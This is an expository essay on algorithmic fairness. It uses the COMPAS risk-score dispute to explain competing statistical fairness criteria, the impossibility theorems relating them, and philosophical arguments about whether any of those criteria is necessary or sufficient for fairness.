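Douglas's proposal about the role of values gives the clearest answer to Sikorski. Under it, a company may consider how harmful a mistake would be when deciding how much evidence to require, but it may not treat its hope that a drug works as evidence that it does. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson proposes that values must not "drive inquiry to a predetermined conclusion". This would also rule out demanding impossible amounts of evidence that the drug is dangerous.

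Performing well and meeting accepted standards are not enough. Optum's health score predicted costs well, which is how the industry judged such products, yet it understated how ill Black patients were.

*Demarcating value demarcation in ML* recommends judging all such proposals by whether they lead to systems that are adequate for their purpose where people use them. A system has to suit its users and their circumstances as well as make accurate predictions. A diagnostic tool might be accurate in every hospital but do harm in one where the doctors trust it too much. This advice is useful when people agree on the purpose, but it cannot settle a dispute about the purpose, like the one over whom Optum's score should serve.

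Johnson would give such questions to ethical review boards, like those that oversee research on human subjects. Rudner suggested, more modestly, that scientists should at least be precise about the value judgements they make and the ones they might have made instead. Developers can do this before anyone agrees on which values are right. A lender, for instance, could publish the thresholds it rejected along with the one it chose.

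## What do the mathematical definitions of fairness require, and why do they conflict?

In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, the commercial risk score at issue in the *Loomis* case, was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, which sold it, replied that a given score meant the same risk for Black and white defendants. Each could cite figures from the same records to support its case, because they defined fairness differently.

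### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS gives each defendant a score from 1 to 10. ProPublica's reporters obtained the scores of everyone assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, according to *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. They kept only the 11,757 people whom the county had scored before trial and matched them to court and jail records by name and date of birth. They counted someone as a reoffender if police arrested them for a new offence within two years.

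Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. ProPublica treated medium and high scores as flags because, according to the company's guide, supervision agencies take more interest in those defendants. The table covers the Black and white defendants with two years of records.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended (base rate) | 1,901 (51.4%) | 966 (39.4%) |
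| Flagged | 2,174 (58.8%) | 854 (34.8%) |
| Did not reoffend but flagged (false positive rate) | 805 of 1,795 (44.8%) | 349 of 1,488 (23.5%) |
| Reoffended but not flagged (false negative rate) | 532 of 1,901 (28.0%) | 461 of 966 (47.7%) |
| Reoffended, among those flagged | 1,369 of 2,174 (63.0%) | 505 of 854 (59.1%) |

ProPublica emphasised the two error rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be flagged, while white defendants who did reoffend were much more likely than Black ones to go unflagged. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the charge of bias. The company relied on the last row, which shows that flagged defendants reoffended at roughly the same rate in both groups.

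Northpointe also objected that medium scores should not count as flags. ProPublica answered that counting only high scores made the disparity worse, with false positive rates of 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white ones. It added that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants of the same age and sex with similar criminal histories and the same later record.

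In another of its answers, ProPublica wrongly concluded that a white defendant with a flag was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. Its own table shows that 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended, compared with 63% of flagged Black defendants. ProPublica based its conclusion on the share of reoffenders who were flagged divided by the share of non-reoffenders who were flagged, which is 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants. This ratio measures how much a flag should raise an estimate of a defendant's risk, but that estimate starts from the base rate, which was higher for Black defendants.

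*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reported an important problem in the files ProPublica built for its two-year figures, so the exact percentages may be inaccurate.

### Criteria that compare groups

The philosopher Brian Hedden has listed eleven statistical criteria of fairness, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though several are closely related. To write the main ones in symbols, let Y be 1 for people who have the outcome and 0 for everyone else, and let Ŷ be 1 for people the model flags and 0 for everyone else. S is a person's score and G is their group, either a or b. P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1) is the share of flagged people who have the outcome.

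*Statistical parity* requires the model to flag the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b).

COMPAS failed statistical parity, with positive prediction rates of 59% for one group and 35% for the other. An auditor can check this criterion without outcome data because its formula does not include the true outcome, Y. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) notes that reliable records of the true outcome are often unavailable. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers statistical parity well suited to hiring and admissions but hard to justify for predictions of reoffending.

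*Equalised odds* requires the false positive rate to be the same in every group, and likewise the false negative rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = b), and

P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, G = b).

COMPAS failed both parts, which was ProPublica's complaint.

*Predictive parity* requires flagged people to have the outcome at the same rate in every group:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = b).

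This rate is the positive predictive value (PPV). COMPAS came within four percentage points of meeting the criterion, which Northpointe cited by name.

*Calibration within groups* applies to scores instead of flags. Among people with a score of s, a share s must have the outcome, whichever group they belong to:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = b) = s.

COMPAS scores are not probabilities, since a score of 7 doesn't mean a 70% risk. They can meet only a weaker condition, which leaves out the final "= s" and requires that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in both groups. Chouldechova found that the scores approximately met this condition.

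Even scores that are perfectly calibrated in both groups can fail predictive parity, because the flagged people in one group may have higher scores than those in the other. Suppose everyone a model flags has a score of either 0.6 or 0.9. If half of the flagged people in group a have the higher score, 75% of them will have the outcome. If only a fifth of the flagged people in group b have the higher score, 66% will.

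Judges have more reason to care about Northpointe's criterion and defendants about ProPublica's, like the loan officer and the applicant in the lending example. In its reply to Northpointe, ProPublica quoted the view that COMPAS might be unbiased "from the perspective of the sentencer" but biased from the defendant's.

### Criteria that concern individuals

A lender could meet statistical parity by accepting the best applicants from one group and choosing at random from another, which would be unfair to the good applicants it turned down. In 2012, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed *individual fairness*, which requires a model to treat similar people similarly. For any two people x and y,

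D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

Here M(x) is the set of chances that x has of receiving each possible decision, D measures how far two people's chances differ, and d measures how different the two people are in ways relevant to the decision. If d is 0.05 for two loan applicants, their chances of getting the loan may differ by at most five percentage points. A lender that accepts only applicants with credit scores of 600 or more gives someone with a score of 600 a 100% chance and someone with 599 no chance. If the lender considers those two applicants nearly alike, it would have to use something like a lottery near the cut-off to meet this condition.

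Somebody has to choose d, the measure of how similar two applicants are. An applicant who spent five years caring for a parent may have the same income and savings as one who worked throughout. Whether they are similar depends on whether the lender should penalise the carer for the gap in employment, which the formula does not specify.

Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed *counterfactual fairness* in 2017. A decision meets it if the person would have had the same chance of it had they belonged to another group:

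P(Ŷ<sub>G←a</sub> = 1 | X = x, G = a) = P(Ŷ<sub>G←b</sub> = 1 | X = x, G = a).

X stands for the other facts recorded about the person, and Ŷ<sub>G←b</sub> for the decision they would have received as a member of group b. Changing the group also changes anything that group membership affects. If being Black made an applicant more likely to live in a certain postcode, the developers have to work out where that applicant would probably have lived had they not been Black.

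To test whether a lending decision would have been the same if the applicant were of another race, developers need a causal model, a map of which facts influence which others. One developer might treat the applicant's postcode as a result of race and change it along with race, while another treats it as the applicant's own choice and keeps it the same. The same decision could then pass one developer's test and fail the other's. Historical evidence can help settle such disagreements, but nobody can observe the life an applicant would have led as a member of another race. It's also unclear what it would mean to change an applicant's race, since race shapes so much of a person's life.

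### Why error rates and predictive parity conflict

Chouldechova's explanation of the COMPAS dispute needs only the confusion matrix. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The number with the outcome is pN, and if FNR is the false negative rate, the model correctly flags

pN × (1 − FNR)

of them. For every PPV correct flags there are 1 − PPV wrong ones, so the number of people it wrongly flags is

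pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV) / PPV.

Dividing this by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV and the same false negative rate, the last two factors are the same for both groups and the first is not, so their false positive rates must differ. The only exceptions are extreme cases, such as a PPV of 100%, where the model never flags anyone wrongly.

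For example, a model might have a PPV of 80% and a false negative rate of 20% in both of these groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Have the outcome | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Do not have the outcome | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, and the model finds the same share of the people with the outcome in each. But group A has more people with the outcome, so the model flags more of its members and wrongly flags a larger number of people. Group A also has fewer people without the outcome, so a larger share of them are wrongly flagged.

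Developers could lower group A's false positive rate to 5% and keep the PPV at 80%, but the model would then miss 400 of the 500 people in group A who have the outcome. They could instead equalise both error rates by raising group B's false positive rate to 20%, but only half of the flags in group B would be correct. Chouldechova calculated from the COMPAS data that matching the false positive rates while holding the PPV at the white defendants' level would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants to about 70%.

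The identity proves that some gap was unavoidable for COMPAS, though not one as large as ProPublica found. If PPV and the false negative rate had been the same for Black defendants as for white ones, the formula gives a false positive rate of 38% for Black defendants instead of 45%. This fits Coston and colleagues' finding that other models could perform about as well as COMPAS with smaller disparities.

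### The conflict for scores

A developer might hope to escape the problem by reporting probabilities and letting someone else set the threshold. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that scores have a similar conflict. They considered three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within groups.
- People without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
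- People with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

The last two are versions of equalised odds for scores. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that all three can hold at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the available data allow perfect prediction.

The proof is short. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score must equal its base rate p. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. Then

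(1 − p)x + py = p.

The last two conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. For groups A and B, with base rates of 50% and 20%, the equation becomes

0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5, or x + y = 1, and

0.8x + 0.2y = 0.2, or 4x + y = 1.

Subtracting one equation from the other leaves 3x = 0, so x is 0 and y is 1. Everyone without the outcome scores 0 and everyone with it scores 1, so prediction must be perfect. Any other pair of unequal base rates gives the same answer. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical and other solutions exist. One is to give everybody the base rate as their score, but a judge would learn nothing about any individual from it. A more informative score that meets all three conditions may not exist.

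The proof applies to scores from any source, so a judge who estimates risks without a computer has the same problem.

Statistical parity also conflicts with equalised odds. Suppose half of group A and a fifth of group B have the outcome, and a model flags a share t of the people with the outcome and a share f of everyone else in both groups. It flags 0.5t + 0.5f of group A and 0.2t + 0.8f of group B. These are equal only if t equals f, in which case flagged people are no more or less likely to have the outcome than anyone else. But statistical parity and predictive parity can both hold. If each group has 1,000 people, a model could flag 200 in each and be right about 160 of them, although it would miss 68% of those with the outcome in group A and only 20% in group B.

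When base rates differ, calibrated scores cannot have the same distribution in both groups, because each group's average score has to match its base rate. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) combine these results in *The Pokémon Theorem* and show that, for scores, every pair of the three main ideas of fairness conflicts when base rates differ, unless the score is useless or perfect. They also point out that researchers found similar conflicts in the 1970s while trying to define fairness for educational and employment tests.

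Their own theorem is broader. Many fairness criteria require some average, such as the share of people flagged, to be the same in both groups. If the groups' data differ at all, no finite list of such criteria can rule out every difference, because the groups will always differ on some further average. This is a good reason not to treat a completed checklist as proof of fairness. But the theorem counts every difference as a potential violation, and some differences may not be unfair to anyone.

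### What near equality allows

The proofs concern exact equality, and few people would call a model unfair because its error rates differed by half a percentage point. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem. If their conditions hold to within a small fraction ε, then either the base rates differ by no more than

f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 0.75)

or prediction is within f(ε) of perfect. For a tolerance of 1%, f is about 0.105. The base rates in the COMPAS data differ by 12 percentage points, so no score could meet all three conditions that closely for those defendants without being nearly perfect. For a tolerance of 5%, f is about 0.32, and the theorem no longer rules anything out for them.

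In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) counted the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and positive predictive value (PPV) that are consistent with Chouldechova's identity. When they allowed each measure to differ between groups by up to five percentage points, they found many combinations for groups whose base rates differed by 10 points, and sometimes by 20. They found more when base rates were close to 50%.

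The COMPAS base rates are an example. A model for those defendants could have these rates without breaking the identity:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| PPV | 64% | 59% |
| False negative rate | 50% | 45% |
| False positive rate | 29.8% | 24.8% |

The gap in false positive rates would fall from 21 points to 5, and flags would be about as reliable as before. However, the model would miss half of the Black reoffenders instead of 28%. It may also be impossible to build such a model from the facts available about defendants.

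The same limitation applies to the experiments that Bell and colleagues ran on five real datasets, which covered school tests, loans, diabetes, and American census data. They used a computer to search for a set of people to flag that met all three criteria within the tolerance. The search succeeded for at least one number of flags in 29 of 32 cases. But it used each person's actual outcome, which is not available to a model making predictions. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that finding a usable model remains an open problem.

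Some of the successes also came from flagging very few people. In the diabetes data, 90% of the women and 45% of the men had the disease, and the criteria could hold at the same time only if the model flagged between 5% and 10% of patients. A model that flags hardly anyone has a false positive rate near zero and a false negative rate near 100% in every group, so the gaps between groups are bound to be small. If the model flagged 10% of patients and 70% of those flags were correct, it would find only about one in nine of the people with diabetes. This might be acceptable for a clinic with only a few places to offer, but it would be a poor way to screen for the disease.

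### Changing what the proofs hold fixed

Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar suggested in 2021 that developers apply different criteria to scores and decisions. The scores could be calibrated, so that a judge knows what they mean, while the decisions based on them have equal error rates. They worked out when such scores exist. The theorems still hold, because decisions with equal error rates will generally not satisfy predictive parity.

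The base rates may misstate how often people in each group reoffend. The COMPAS figures of 51% and 39% are rates of re-arrest, and Chouldechova notes that American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. Arrests also depend on how closely police watch each group, so a model could have equal error rates across groups for re-arrest but unequal ones for actual reoffending, or the reverse.

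Base rates can also change. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, point out that the impossibility results treat people's behaviour as fixed, although people may respond to the penalties and rewards attached to a decision. In their mathematical model, an institution first adjusts its decisions so that both groups have the same error rates, then changes the consequences for each group until both behave alike. The base rates are then equal, so equalised odds and predictive parity can both hold.

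For instance, if half the passengers in one group dodged fares and a fifth of those in another did, the railway could raise the fine for the first group until its rate also fell to a fifth. Two passengers caught without a ticket might then pay different fines because of the groups they belonged to. Penn and Patty show that group-based fines aren't always necessary, since equal penalties can sometimes produce equal behaviour. They also compare such fines to ones that rise with income, which many people accept. Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy, would instead try to resolve the conflict by reforming the institutions and social conditions behind the decision.

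## Does any mathematical definition capture what fairness is?

When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect model can hardly ever meet both equalised odds and predictive parity. Anyone who thinks fairness requires both must conclude that almost every predictive model is unfair. Another possibility is that fairness doesn't require both.

A criterion is *necessary* for fairness if every fair model meets it, and *sufficient* if every model that meets it is fair. A criterion that is neither might still be useful as evidence, just as a fever suggests an infection even though some infections cause no fever and some fevers have other causes. One example of a fair model that breaks a criterion is enough to show that the criterion isn't necessary.

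### Coins in two rooms

*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) gives such an example. Each person in a population gets a weighted coin at random and is randomly assigned to room A or room B. Each coin is labelled with its true chance of landing heads. A predictor uses that number as the person's score and predicts heads for everyone who scores above 0.5. It ignores the room, and no other method could be expected to do as well.

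In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 people have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as labelled, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.6875 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.3125 | 0.48 |
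| False positive rate | 3 of 10 (30%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| False negative rate | 1 of 10 (10%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Heads, among people flagged | 9 of 12 (75%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Tails, among people not flagged | 7 of 8 (87.5%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Wrong predictions | 4 of 20 (20%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| People flagged | 12 of 20 (60%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| False positive rate ÷ false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
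| People flagged ÷ people who get heads | 1.2 | 1 |

Each row gives a proposed fairness criterion, and the predictor fails all ten. It passes only calibration within groups, because a coin labelled 0.75 lands heads 75% of the time in either room. Hedden concludes that none of the ten is necessary for fairness, though calibration might be.

The gaps arise because room A's coins are easier to predict than room B's, which all have close to even odds of landing heads. A group's error rates therefore depend on how many borderline cases it contains as well as on how the model treats them.

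Hedden argues that we could attach prizes and penalties to the coin predictions and still nobody would be treated worse because of their room. This is a reply to the possible objection that the example can't tell us much about fairness, because nothing is at stake when someone guesses how a coin will land.

### Are the rooms like social groups?

Race has a history of oppression and affects people's circumstances and behaviour, whereas the rooms in Hedden's example have no such history and no effect on the coins. Hedden accepts this but replies that a necessary condition has no exceptions, so even an unrealistic exception refutes it. That is a good reply to the claim that every fair model must have equal error rates, but a weaker one if the claim is limited to groups with a history of injustice.

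Lazar and Stone make a claim of this second kind, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group than for an advantaged one, and if developers could make it more accurate for the disadvantaged group without unreasonably compromising its predictions for the advantaged group. The coin predictor is less accurate in room B, but it doesn't meet these conditions because nobody there is disadvantaged and nobody could improve the predictions. By contrast, the earlier model with error rates of 5% for a large group and 30% for a small one might well be unfair, since an alternative had error rates of 8% for both.

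Lazar and Stone's test requires someone to decide what counts as an unreasonable compromise and what counts as accuracy. In ProPublica's data, COMPAS misclassified 36% of Black defendants and 33% of white defendants, a fairly small gap. A critic using Lazar and Stone's argument against COMPAS would probably have to add that the *kind* of mistake matters.

Another objection concerns how the predictor gets its information. *People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023) summarises a reply to Hedden by Hertweck and three colleagues. They point out that each coin's label gives that coin's own chances, while a real model judges one person from the records of others. They think error-rate criteria should apply only to predictions based on the records of others. Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, answers with a version of the example in which the coins come from factory batches, every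 coin in a batch has the same bias, and the labels record how earlier coins from the batch landed. The predictor now judges each coin from how other coins landed, and it still seems fair.

David Grant defends equalised odds by revising it to compare a model's flags with the facts at the time of the decision, such as whether a defendant's real risk was high enough to justify detention, rather than with what happened later. In the coin example, the predictor flagged everyone whose coin favoured heads and nobody else. By Grant's standard it made no mistakes, so both error rates are zero in both rooms and the example no longer refutes equalised odds.

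Grant is concerned about what the Encyclopedia calls "evidentiary unfairness". Living in a poor neighbourhood predicts loan default, so a reliable borrower who lives there has trouble showing their reliability, while an equally reliable borrower from a rich neighbourhood does not. This is a more convincing reason to care about error rates than the mere fact that they differ. Grant's version is hard to apply, though, because an auditor can find out whether a defendant reoffended but can't observe how likely they were to reoffend.

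### Does a calibrated score mean the same for everyone?

Hedden's argument allows that fairness may require calibration but does not show that it does. The usual reason for requiring calibration is that a score should mean the same thing whoever receives it. Fleisher imagines a college whose applicants get scores from 1 to 10. Men who score 7 have a 70% chance of graduating, and women who score 7 have a 60% chance. Admissions staff who knew this would have a reason to prefer a man to a woman with the same score.

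Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, objects that everyone belongs to many groups at once. Hu imagines a model that has given a score of 8 to people of two races, two ages and both sexes, with equal numbers in each of the eight combinations. Emily is a white woman aged 20, and Jamal is a Black man aged 35. The table shows how often people with a score of 8 have the outcome in each group that Emily or Jamal belongs to.

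| Group | Emily | Jamal |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 80% | 80% |
| Age | 80% | 80% |
| Sex | 67.5% | 92.5% |
| Race, age and sex combined | 70% | 80% |

The model is calibrated for race and for age but not for sex. Emily's score means an 80% risk if we think of her as white, 67.5% if we think of her as a woman, and 70% if we consider her race, age and sex together. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A person belongs to many groups with different rates, and the rates don't show which group to use. Anyone who says calibration by race makes Emily's and Jamal's scores mean the same thing is assuming that race is the right group for both.

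Defenders could reply that calibration is only about averages, so it doesn't guarantee that Emily's own score is accurate. Hu thinks calibration then loses most of its appeal, since it is "cold comfort" to Emily that white people's scores are accurate on average. Defenders could also calibrate the model for more groups, including combinations such as young white women. This would help, but no imperfect model can be calibrated for every possible group, because the people it gets wrong are themselves a possible group.

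That last point is less worrying than the table, since nobody would recognise a model's mistakes as a social group, while almost everyone thinks sex is a group that matters. Hu allows that calibration might have some other justification or help auditors find other kinds of unfairness. The argument also applies to other group criteria when people use them to draw conclusions about individuals.

Calibration may also conflict with the idea that a model should ignore group membership. In another of Hedden's examples, the coins have no labels, but everyone in room A has a coin with a 10% chance of heads and everyone in room B has one with a 30% chance. The scores can be calibrated only if they take the room into account. Hedden would be inclined to use the room and give up the requirement to ignore group membership. Someone who thinks courts should never use race to score defendants might prefer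 to give up calibration.

Fleisher offers a counterexample to the claim that fairness requires calibration. A city has to decide which houses to treat for lead paint, which can poison children. Treatment costs little compared with the harm it prevents, so the city's system gives every house the maximum score of 10. Black homeowners are more likely to have lead paint, so a 10 means a higher risk for them than for white homeowners, and the score is not calibrated. Yet every house gets treated, and nobody has a reasonable complaint. One could object that a system that gives every house the same score is hardly making predictions. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, also denies that calibration is necessary, arguing that people do not ordinarily think a lack of it makes hiring unfairly biased.

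### Base rate tracking

The weaker form of calibration, which COMPAS roughly met, requires only that a score correspond to the same risk in every group, so it can miss obvious discrimination. Suppose a bank scores applicants by postcode alone, giving everyone in the north 0.5 and everyone in the south 0.1, when 12% of applicants in the north and 10% in the south default, whatever their race. The scores meet this standard because Black and white applicants with the same score default at the same rate. But if 80% of Black applicants and 20% of white ones live in the north, the average score is 0.42 for Black applicants and 0.18 for white ones, a gap of 24 percentage points, although their default rates differ by only 1.2 points.

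Benjamin Eva has used a similar case to argue that the weaker form isn't sufficient for fairness. Eva's own criterion is *base rate tracking*, which Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, states as follows: the difference between two groups' average scores should equal the difference between their base rates. In symbols,

average score of a − average score of b = p<sub>a</sub> − p<sub>b</sub>.

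The idea is that a model should treat groups differently only as far as they really differ. The coin predictor passes, since the average score and the base rate are both 50% in each room.

Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, proved that Eva's criterion, base rate tracking, is strictly weaker than calibration, so every calibrated score satisfies it. They also proved that base rate tracking conflicts with equalised odds except in trivial cases, so replacing calibration with it doesn't avoid the impossibility results.

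Because the criterion compares averages, mistakes within a group can cancel out. Eva accepts this and describes a model that scores drivers by their credit rating. In this example, the four kinds of driver are equally common.

| Drivers | Real risk | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Young, good credit | 3.75% | 5% |
| Young, bad credit | 3.75% | 10% |
| Old, good credit | 2.5% | 5% |
| Old, bad credit | 5% | 10% |

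Young and old drivers both have an average risk of 3.75% and an average score of 7.5%. The model isn't calibrated, because a score of 10% means a higher risk for old drivers than for young ones, while a score of 5% means a lower risk. Eva considers the model fair to both age groups because the two errors balance out. Hu disagrees, because credit ratings don't predict how safely young people drive, yet young drivers with bad credit get double the score of other young drivers. An old driver with good credit also gains nothing from the model's leniency towards old drivers with bad credit.

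Base rate tracking has counterexamples too. Fleisher's lead-paint system fails it because every house gets the same score despite different base rates. The Encyclopedia mentions airport security, where everyone's bags are scanned although some passengers pose more risk, and many people regard this equal treatment as fair. Grant imagines a credit model that overestimates the risk of some Black applicants, but only ones so safe that they all get their loans anyway. Eva intends the criterion to judge the predictions themselves, whatever anyone does with them, so a false prediction need not be fair just because it is harmless. These examples are more of a problem for someone who thinks fairness is mainly about how institutions treat people.

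### The costs of mistakes

Long (2020) disputes ProPublica's view of COMPAS in *Fairness in machine learning*, arguing that equal false positive rates have no bearing on fairness. Long and others point out that people can equalise the rates by making a model worse. In the coin example, the predictor could match room A's error rates to room B's by flagging about 63% of the people with 0.75 coins and about 30% of those with 0.125 coins. Room A would then have eight wrong predictions instead of four, and room B would still have eight. Philosophers call this levelling down, because it makes some people worse off without benefiting anyone.

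This shows that equal error rates don't guarantee fairness, but unequal ones may still be harmful. A defender of equalised odds could ask for equal rates only where they come from better predictions.

According to the Encyclopedia, Long thinks fairness requires institutions to give equal weight to the risks and harms of error for each group. If a mistake harms one group more, the threshold for that group should differ. Suppose a court thinks releasing someone who goes on to reoffend is four times as bad as needlessly detaining someone. It would then detain people whose probability of reoffending is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. If needless detention does twice as much harm to members of one group, perhaps because more of them would lose their jobs, their threshold would be 2/(2 + 4), or 33%.

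A court could then treat two defendants with a 25% risk differently because of their race, which American law would probably regard as disparate treatment. Hedden suggests that such thresholds may be too controversial to be realistically adopted. The court would also guess each defendant's circumstances from their group, when it could ask whether they had a job to lose.

How much an error harms someone also depends on what happens to the people flagged. Clinton Castro imagines a city that uses a risk score to offer free anger-management counselling to defendants who are likely to commit violence. Men are more likely to be violent, so the score wrongly flags a larger share of nonviolent men than of nonviolent women. The false positive rates are unequal, as they were with COMPAS, but it is hard to see why anyone would complain about being offered free counselling they didn't need.

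### Error ratios as evidence

*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) compares the number of people wrongly flagged as high risk with the number of reoffenders missed. In ProPublica's data, COMPAS wrongly flagged about 151 Black defendants for every 100 Black reoffenders it missed, but only about 76 white defendants for every 100 white reoffenders it missed. A court that cared less about needlessly detaining Black people than white people would produce numbers like these.

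Unequal ratios can also arise without any such attitude. The coin predictor uses the same threshold in both rooms, yet it makes three false positives and one false negative in room A, and four of each in room B. Differences in base rates can have a similar effect. Hellman therefore treats unequal ratios as a sign of possible unfairness rather than as unfairness in itself. An auditor who found them could then check whether the court had used different thresholds, or whether anyone had looked for a model with a better balance.

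Babic and Johnson King use the same ratio because they think fairness requires decision-makers to care equally about everyone they score. They treat a difference in the ratio between groups as evidence of unequal care unless someone can explain it. This fits the ordinary idea that unfairness is connected to how seriously people take each other's interests. But equal ratios can't prove equal care, because an indifferent court could by chance make mistakes in the same proportions for both groups.

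Fleisher extends this approach to all statistical criteria. Meeting a criterion can be evidence that a system is fair, and failing it can be evidence that the system is unfair, but further facts can overturn either conclusion. In the counselling example, we have much less reason to worry about unequal false positive rates once we know what the flags are for. This explains why each criterion can seem important even though they all have counterexamples. It also means the impossibility theorems don't rule out fairness, since a system can be fair without meeting every criterion.

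The disadvantage of Fleisher's account is that it makes fairness criteria less useful for settling disputes. ProPublica and Northpointe could both present their figures as evidence, and the account gives no formula for weighing one against the other. They would have to argue about policing, detention and the alternatives to COMPAS, which were probably the right subjects for their dispute.

### Beliefs about what the data show

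Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) call the moral justification for a fairness metric a crucial question that people often neglect. In 2016, Sorelle Friedler, Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian argued that the justification depends partly on what someone believes about the data. They distinguished the qualities that ought to matter for a decision, such as academic ability, from the measurements that a model has to rely on instead, such as test results.

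Suppose applicants from one group average 60 on a university's entrance test and applicants from another average 50. Someone might believe that the scores closely reflect real differences in ability, a worldview Friedler and colleagues called "what you see is what you get". If it is true, the university can be fair by treating applicants with similar scores similarly, even if it admits more people from the first group. Someone else might believe that the groups are equally able and that the gap comes from the test. Under this worldview, "we're all equal", the university has a good reason to aim for statistical parity, which means equal admission rates. Each policy would be unfair if the other belief were true. Treating similar scores alike would pass on the test's bias, while equal admission rates would turn away abler applicants from one group in favour of less able ones from the other.

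Friedler and colleagues treated the worldviews as assumptions because nobody can observe ability directly and compare it with the scores. This is often true, but there is sometimes partial evidence. Blood tests showed that Optum's cost data understated how ill Black patients were, and a health survey suggested that Oakland's drug arrests did not reflect drug use. Both sources have errors of their own, but they are still very useful.

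The two worldviews also omit the common possibility that the gap in ability is real and has an unjust cause, such as worse schools. More accurate tests would confirm such a gap. The university would then have to decide whether to compound the injustice by taking the scores at face value, and evidence about the test wouldn't settle that question.

### Can anyone isolate race or sex?

Group criteria need a variable for the group, such as G in the earlier formulas. Many also lend themselves to comparing people who differ only in their group. Fabian Beigang, for example, has proposed matching otherwise similar members of two groups and checking predictive parity and equalised odds among the matched people.

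Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that race and sex can't be separated from other facts in this way. The Encyclopedia illustrates their view with a model that predicts who will become a good programmer. The data don't record sex, but the model learns that people who studied mathematics do well. Society steers men towards mathematics and women away from it. If being likely to study mathematics is part of what it is to be male in that society, the model has used sex after all. The same difficulty arises with two loan applicants of different races and incomes. Some people will say the bank may treat them differently because their incomes differ. Others will say that lower income is part of what being Black amounts to in an unequal society, so matching applicants on income removes part of what the comparison was supposed to test.

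Naftali Weinberger replies that researchers can study the signals of race or sex instead. They could send employers identical CVs under names that suggest different races. If the employers respond differently, the name caused the difference, and researchers don't need a theory of what race is to show that. The reply works well when someone reacts to a recognisable signal, but it is harder to apply to a model with hundreds of inputs, where a college subject may be both a signal of sex and a fair indication of skill.

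The Encyclopedia distinguishes two conclusions that critics might draw. The stronger is that if a criterion defines social groups by a label in the data, satisfying it has no bearing on fairness between the real groups. This seems to go too far. ProPublica relied on such labels, and its finding that people recorded as Black were more often wrongly flagged is worth knowing under any theory of race. The weaker conclusion is that anyone who uses a criterion should state and defend the understanding of race or sex behind it. Beigang's matching would need such a defence, because its results depend on which differences the analyst treats as separate from race.

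### Where the parties agree

Few of these philosophers think meeting a criterion is enough to make a model fair. Hu concludes from the literature that few of the proposed conditions are even possibly necessary for fairness and none is sufficient, though Fleisher cites Beigang as treating such conditions as sufficient to avoid unfair discrimination. Hedden, who defends calibration, thinks fairness may also require that a model not use race or proxies for it. Eva does not present base rate tracking as sufficient either.

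They also largely agree that a failed criterion can be a reason to investigate. Hedden says this even of the ten criteria that the coin predictor fails, because failing one might show that a model is relying on group membership.

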